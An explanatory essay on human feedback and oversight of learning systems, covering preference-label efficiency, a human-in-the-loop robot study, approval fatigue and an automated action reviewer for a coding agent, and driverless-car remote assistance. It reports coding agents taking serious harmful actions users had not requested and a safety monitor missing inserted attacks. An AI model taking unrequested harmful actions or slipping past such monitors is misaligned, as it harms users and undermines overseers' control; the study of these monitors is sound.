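An exploration rule that sounds sensible can still waste nearly all of its labels. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give an example with three possible answers, of which A is good and B and C are equally poor. An earlier method doesn't know how B and C compare with A, so it favours B and C in order to find out. But it draws both answers in each pair from the same policy, so people keep comparing B with C. With a probability of at least 16%, the policy stays clearly worse than the best one for up to

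½ · e^(R/β)

comparisons, where R is the largest possible score and β is the weight on staying close to the original model. If R/β is 20, that is 243 million comparisons.

Always comparing new answers with the original model's doesn't solve the problem, because if the original model is poor, the new answer nearly always wins and the label adds little information. Li and Yan instead compare an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy. They prove that regret then grows only slightly faster than √T when β is small. Their proof covers a fixed list of answers without any prompts, and part of the bound grows with the square of the number of answers. A language model can write far too many answers for the bound to be useful. Still, the case of a poor original model shows that online labelling can fail if the system compares the wrong pairs.

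The number of labels needed also depends on how close the two answers in each pair are in score. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, try to predict the better answer in each pair of a fixed pool. Suppose the labels so far put the score gap between 1 and 5 for one pair, and between −0.5 and 0.7 for another. The first range is wider, but all of it is above zero, so the better answer is already clear. Their method, like selective sampling, therefore selects the second pair for labeling.

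Near-ties therefore largely determine how many labels are needed. If two scores differ by 0.2, people prefer the better answer 55% of the time, and a majority vote needs about 270 labels to be right 95% of the time. If the scores differ by 0.1, the vote needs about 1,080 labels. The method needs fewer labels per pair than this because a label on one pair also gives information about similar pairs, but halving the smallest gap still roughly quadruples the total. The theory assumes a linear score and no exact ties, since no number of labels could settle a tie.

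### Do the savings hold for people?

Asghari and colleagues obtained their tenfold saving with a simulated judge, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro that learned from real human feedback and is much larger than the model in training. They argue that the judge's complex preferences make the results more likely to carry over to people. But the judge chooses at random according to the Bradley–Terry formula, so its mistakes have exactly the form assumed in training the reward models. Human mistakes may not fit that form, because people disagree with one another, change their standards and get tired.

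Christiano and colleagues compared human and synthetic labels. On the simulated robots, human labels were 50% to 100% as useful as synthetic ones. On most of the Atari games, human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. The researchers suggest that contractors made errors, judged inconsistently and worked at an uneven pace, which may have concentrated the labels on narrow parts of a game. One simulated robot learned irregularly because a contractor departed from the labelling schedule.

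Agents sometimes learned better from human feedback than from the true score. In the driving game Enduro, contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, which helped the agent learn to overtake, something it rarely did by chance. These comparisons all used only one training run with human labels per task.

The tenfold saving in labels could hold even if human labels are lower in quality than simulated ones. If every human label were half as informative, offline and guided training would both need twice as many, and the ratio between them would stay the same. The ratio would shrink if people were less reliable on the pairs that the guided method selects. People may also take longer to judge these pairs. If a random pair takes 30 seconds and a selected pair takes 90, a tenfold saving in labels is only about a threefold saving in human time.

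Developers could check this by having people label a mixture of random and selected pairs without telling them which is which. They would need to record how long each label takes and repeat some pairs to measure consistency. Different people should then judge the trained models, so that the final score doesn't depend on the labelers.

### Rare errors and average accuracy

Most of these experiments aim for a high average, which can hide rare but serious errors. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 asks about a dangerous combination of medicines. A reward model that picks the wrong answer on all of these prompts loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. A test of 1,000 random prompts has a 37% chance of including no such prompts.

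Using fewer labels makes the problem worse if the prompts are random. With 200,000 labels, people would judge about 200 pairs of answers on this topic, but with 20,000 they would judge about 20. Guided choice in Asghari and colleagues' experiment doesn't compensate for this, because it selects the answers but not the prompts. They suggest selecting prompts as a next step, but that might still miss the gap if the 100 networks' shared internal representation leaves out what makes an answer dangerous, as the CoinRun agent's representation apparently left out the coin.

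Training against the reward model also makes its rare mistakes more common in the output. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives its highest scores to 1% of a language model's answers. If the system writes 16 answers and picks the highest-scoring one, it will choose one of these bad answers about 15% of the time.

Wolf and colleagues therefore compared the full distributions of the reward model's and the judge's scores, as well as their averages. When the policy moved far from its starting point, the mismatch between the distributions grew again in every round, which was not visible from the averages alone.

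Zhao and Jun's goal of getting every pair right includes rare cases only if they are in the pool, and it gives a dangerous answer the same importance as a slightly clumsy one. It can also use most of the labels on near-ties, where people hardly care which answer wins.

A developer could instead reserve some of the labels for prompts where a mistake would be serious. For these prompts, people should also say whether each answer is acceptable, because a comparison can't show that both answers are dangerous. If they check 3,000 of the trained model's answers to such prompts, chosen at random, and find no serious error, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of serious errors is about 0.1%. They would have to check a new sample each time the model changes substantially.

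## Studies of human overseers and of systems in use

In many tests of takeover rules, a program acts as the overseer and steps in whenever the learner's action differs too much from its own, but people behave differently. In *Q-OIL* (November 2026), eight people who had controlled robots remotely before each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks. The arm learned by HIL-SERL's method while they watched it from two camera views and took over with a 3D mouse. The 24 training runs contained about 200,000 steps, and people controlled roughly 40,000 of them, or 20%.

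### People react to stalled progress

The researchers judged each takeover using V*, the value function of a strong reference policy they trained for each task. The only reward comes at the end of a successful attempt, so V* is higher when the reference policy would need fewer steps to finish.

All eight participants tended to step in after the robot's recent progress, meaning the change in V* over the last several steps, had been flat or negative. They didn't seem to be reacting to single bad actions, because the robot's actions in the states where they took over were about as good, measured by V*, as its actions elsewhere.

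The set-up may have encouraged this pattern. The researchers write that participants stepped in when they judged the robot to be failing or making too little progress. If the instructions used similar words, participants may have been following them. Waiting also does no harm when a simulated arm stalls, but a car can go from steady progress to a collision within a second.

By the same standard, many of the corrections were poor. The human's action had a higher value than the robot's in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections, and picking one of the two at random would give 50%. During takeovers, the estimated time to finish the task after each human action averaged 3.16 times what it would have been after the best action in the same state. During full demonstrations, it averaged 1.91 times. About 30% of takeovers left the arm farther from success than it was at the start.

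These figures may understate the quality of people's corrections. V* may be inaccurate for strategies that the reference policy never uses, such as grasping an object from the left when the policy would grasp it from the right. In the states where people had corrected the robot, the final policies often chose different actions, although people and policies both succeeded about 70–80% of the time. Either way, a learner that copies every correction will copy many actions that are poor or don't fit its own strategy, so more takeovers don't always produce better training data.

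### Predicting when people will step in

The researchers turned the finding about progress into a model of the overseer. At step t, the probability of an intervention is

α if V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k}) < δ, and β otherwise.

Here k is how many steps the person looks back, δ is the least progress they accept, α is the probability that they step in when progress is too slow, and β is the probability that they step in when it isn't. Suppose k is 10, δ is 0.05, and V* was 0.40 ten steps ago. If V* is now 0.41, the person steps in with probability α. If it is now 0.50, they step in with probability β, even if the latest action was a mistake that lowered V* by 0.02.

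The table shows how well three models predicted interventions in recordings that the researchers had set aside for testing.

| Model of the overseer | Share of predicted interventions that happened | Share of actual interventions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in at random, as often as people do | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Steps in after a bad action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Steps in when progress stalls | 17.5% | 60.6% |

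The progress model did best, but more than four in five of the interventions it predicted never happened. It leaves out much of what makes people step in.

Even a rough model of a human overseer can help researchers compare learning algorithms. Four people supervised six algorithms on two simulated tasks, and the researchers ranked the algorithms by their final success rates. Simulated overseers that reacted to stalled progress produced the same ranking. With 720 possible orders, this match is unlikely to be luck, though four people make a small reference group. Simulated overseers that reacted to single bad actions ranked the algorithms differently and placed HG-DAgger too high. The neural experts in several tests of takeover rules intervened for similar reasons, so some of those rankings might change if people did the overseeing.

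### Corrections as hints for exploration

Because corrections are often poor, Q-OIL uses them mainly as hints about where to explore. Each step under human control earns a small bonus, which makes the policy more likely to try similar actions. The policy also learns to copy the corrections, but with a small weight, so it can still learn better actions from the task reward.

A bonus for being rescued could bring back the delivery robot's problem, where a takeover makes the choice that led to it look good. Q-OIL therefore uses two critics. The task critic learns only from the task reward. The other critic, which trains the policy, learns the target

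r + b + γQ_task(s′, a′)

for a human-controlled step, and the same target without b for the robot's own steps. Suppose b is 0.1, γ is 0.99, there is no task reward yet, and the task critic values the next state at 0.50. The target for the human's action is 0.595. For the mistake one step earlier, a single critic would learn 0.99 × 0.595, or about 0.59, so the mistake would inherit most of the bonus. With two critics, the target for the mistake is about 0.49. In simulation, Q-OIL's success rate was stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while a version with one critic got worse as the bonus grew.

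The bonus loses influence if takeovers become rarer, because every recorded step is equally likely to be sampled in training. If a human controls 2,000 of the first 10,000 steps and 500 of the next 30,000, the share of all recorded steps with a bonus falls from 20% to about 6%.

On three tasks with a real robot arm, Q-OIL had 10–50% higher success rates than the alternatives and needed almost 30% less human effort. One person supervised all the training runs. The researchers also used Q-OIL to improve large pretrained policies on two tasks for a two-armed robot. The comparison method in the table is essentially Q-OIL without the bonus.

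| Task | Method | Human share of training steps | Success on the full task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack pocket | Without the bonus | 25.2% | 0% of 30 tests |
| | Q-OIL | 18.1% | 50% of 30 tests |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | Without the bonus | 23.8% | 30% of 10 tests |
| | Q-OIL | 10.7% | 70% of 10 tests |

The difference on the bottle task is far too large to be due to chance in the tests, though another training run might give a different result. Ten tests are too few to establish a difference on the coffee task. On the bottle task, the number of takeovers fell from 36 to 17, a larger drop than in the human's share of steps, so the average takeover probably got longer.

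Q-OIL's lead over other methods was largest when the overseer was weak. In simulations with an overseer who always succeeded, most methods learned quickly and HG-DAgger was competitive.

### When approval becomes a habit

The participants in the Q-OIL study supervised a robot that often needed help, but people who supervise software agents may have to answer many requests in which nothing is wrong. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked by default for the user's approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

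Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because if only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work, so they evidently don't approve everything. But people can also reject a plan because they would prefer a different one, which is a much more common reason than danger.

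A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Through a research vendor, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Only 143, or 13.6%, blocked the command. About 17% blocked it when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

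Testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own files. Part of the decline may also have occurred because people who click through quickly see more requests, and so were more likely to reach 50. But even early in a session, about five in six testers approved the dangerous command, so fatigue can't explain most of the failures.

Anthropic also ran the same commands through *auto mode*, in which a program reviews each action and blocks risky ones. It blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%. The program blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked six that the program allowed. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943, or 89.6%, so human review added almost nothing to the program's protection here. These figures don't show how often the program blocks safe commands, so they don't show how well it distinguishes dangerous commands from safe ones.

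Anthropic was arguing for its own product, but the planted commands make this result more convincing than the usage data it published alongside. In that data, 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions that its safety systems had flagged contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode. But users chose the mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The safety systems may also flag different kinds of sessions in the two modes.

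In Claude Code's auto mode, the program decides when a person must step in. It goes back to asking for manual approval after it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. The person therefore gets fewer requests, and they come after the program has flagged several actions as suspicious. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### When help is rarely needed

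People can also lose attention when nothing goes wrong for long periods. If a developer reviews 100 commands a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous, they will see a dangerous one about every ten days. If they catch 13.6% of these, they will block one about every 74 days, which gives them little practice in recognising danger and little reason to expect it.

The experiment with testers can't separate this effect from approval fatigue, because the requests were both frequent and almost all harmless. Researchers could separate the two by giving some groups ten requests an hour and others 100, with either 1% or 10% of the requests dangerous at each rate. People should miss a larger proportion of the dangerous requests at 100 an hour than at ten if fatigue is the main problem, and at 1% than at 10% if the rarity of danger is.

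There is less direct evidence about overseers who only watch. The ThriftyDAgger user study shows how hard it is to watch three robots at once, but it doesn't test whether people stay alert over time. People who rarely intervene may well get worse at intervening, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues, but none of these studies has measured how quickly that happens or how many practice interventions would prevent it.

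### How users of coding agents change with experience

Many experienced users stop approving each action and instead interrupt the agent when they want to change something. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's instruction and the moment the agent stops), compared with 5% among users with about ten sessions.

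Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people oversee the agent. New users can reject an action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when necessary. This interpretation fits the data, but the comparison is partly between different people. The approval figures cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start, or given it harder tasks.

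Interrupting a larger share of turns doesn't necessarily mean closer supervision, because the length of turns matters as much as the interruption rate. For example, a new user who interrupts 5% of 45-second turns would step in about once every 15 minutes of the agent's work, while an experienced user who interrupts 9% of two-minute turns would step in about once every 22 minutes. Separate economic research by Anthropic found that Claude does more work per instruction for people who know more about the subject, though this measures expertise and not experience with the tool.

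The choice of statistic also affects how independent the agents appear. Anthropic emphasises that the 99.9th percentile of turn length almost doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. But only one turn in 1,000 is longer than this percentile, and the median turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over the same months.

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in sampled records from June 2026 of GitHub Copilot, another company's coding agent. In 13 million sessions, the software called a language model 761 million times, or about 59 times per session. Users gave instructions only occasionally, and each instruction started a long series of model calls and tool use. Approving every step would take people far more time than giving the instructions.

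### What an interruption means

If developers used interruptions as training data and penalised every one, the agent would learn that some of its successful work was bad. RLIF gives a robot a negative reward whenever a human steps in, on the assumption that something has gone wrong. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone, in another 7% they wanted to do the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their mind about the task.

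Claude itself classified these reasons, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from checking the conversations by hand. A developer who wanted to train on interruptions could ask a small random sample of users why they stepped in and compare their answers with the model's labels.

The agent also stops to ask for clarification, and it does this more often than people interrupt it. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In about a third of its stops it offers the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asks for approval or confirmation. As with other robot-gated help, relying on the agent to ask fails when the agent is confidently wrong, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

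Within Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same months, the agent's success rate on the hardest category of tasks doubled. Better models could explain both changes, but employees also had more practice with the tool by December and may have given it different work. The intervention average also covers all sessions, while the success rate covers only the hardest tasks.

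Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built. It estimated that a human was involved in some way in 73% of them, and it considers this an upper bound. The rate was 67% on the most complex tasks and 87% on the simplest. About 8,000 of the actions (0.8%), such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. The overall rate of involvement doesn't show whether a person checked those actions.

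### How often driverless cars ask for help

There is no public figure for how often driverless cars need help from remote staff. In February 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All of them refused to disclose the figure, according to the senator's report, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Autonomous Car Companies Will Not Tell U.S. Senator*. Waymo said that improvements had "materially reduced" requests for help, according to Gadget Review's *Robotaxi Companies Refuse To Say*.

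A phrase like that is ambiguous without numbers. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles a week and asks for help once every 500 miles, which makes 2,000 requests. If it later drives three million miles a week and asks once every 1,000 miles, the rate has halved but the number of requests has risen to 3,000. The rate indicates to the public how independent the cars are, while the number of requests determines how many staff must be available.

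The measured intervention rate also depends on the kind of help remote staff give. Tesla was the only one of the seven companies to say that its remote staff can drive a car directly. If remote staff only give advice when a car requests it, they never control the car, so its intervention rate is zero by the usual definition even if it requests help every mile. A useful disclosure would include the number of requests per mile, how long each one takes, and how often the car is already stopped or in danger when it makes one.

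### Waymo's freeway ban and its crash record

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). It continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel and to offer driverless rides on other streets.

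Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier restriction, and Waymo had made corrections before gradually resuming freeway rides from late July. The department said that cars had continued to enter construction zones despite the changes. Because the cars share software, a fleet can repeat an error quickly, and a correction that misses the cause leaves every car exposed to it. Three cars entering the same closure therefore reflect one shared weakness rather than three independent failures.

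Waymo says the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June. This record is compatible with the ban, because entering a closed lane without hitting anything doesn't count as a crash. The figures also end before the November incidents and don't show how the cars perform in construction zones, where the danger may be much higher than average.

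The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent US research organisation funded by insurers, also found that Waymo's cars crash less often. Over about 50 million driverless miles, they had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

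Before making the comparison, the researchers discarded about a quarter of the reported crashes because they were duplicates, happened off public roads or weren't really crashes, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). They then kept only those that a typical human driver would probably have reported to the police. They could make the comparison only for Waymo. US companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* points out, and Waymo is the only major operator that volunteers its driverless mileage.

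This study compares human drivers with the cars and their remote staff together, so it can't show how much the staff contribute or whether more or less help would be safer. Showing that would require comparing similar trips under different rules for when a car requests help. Software updates also complicate the comparison. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles that older versions drove.

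### From corrections back to training

Records of how people oversee an AI system rarely show what the system learns from that oversight. Anthropic reports that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions, and the account holders in its analysis of flagged sessions had agreed to let their data be used for training. Some user corrections may therefore influence later models. But neither of Anthropic's two 2026 studies of Claude Code measures how many corrections have this effect, or whether models trained on them need fewer corrections.

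Anthropic describes one cycle of finding and fixing errors in the program that reviews actions in auto mode. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work and shared the ones that the program missed. Anthropic then improved the program, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Testing on unseen attacks makes this good evidence of improvement, although the errors came from hired testers and not from users.

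A driverless-car company could test its fixes in a similar way. Suppose its cars ask for help in 40 of every 1,000 construction zones before an update and in 10 afterwards. The cars may have learned to handle the zones, or they may be using new maps to avoid them. The update may also have raised the threshold for asking, in which case the cars could be making more mistakes with less help. To distinguish these explanations, the company could run both versions of the software on recordings of construction zones kept out of training, and count each version's requests for help and the wrong turns it did not detect.
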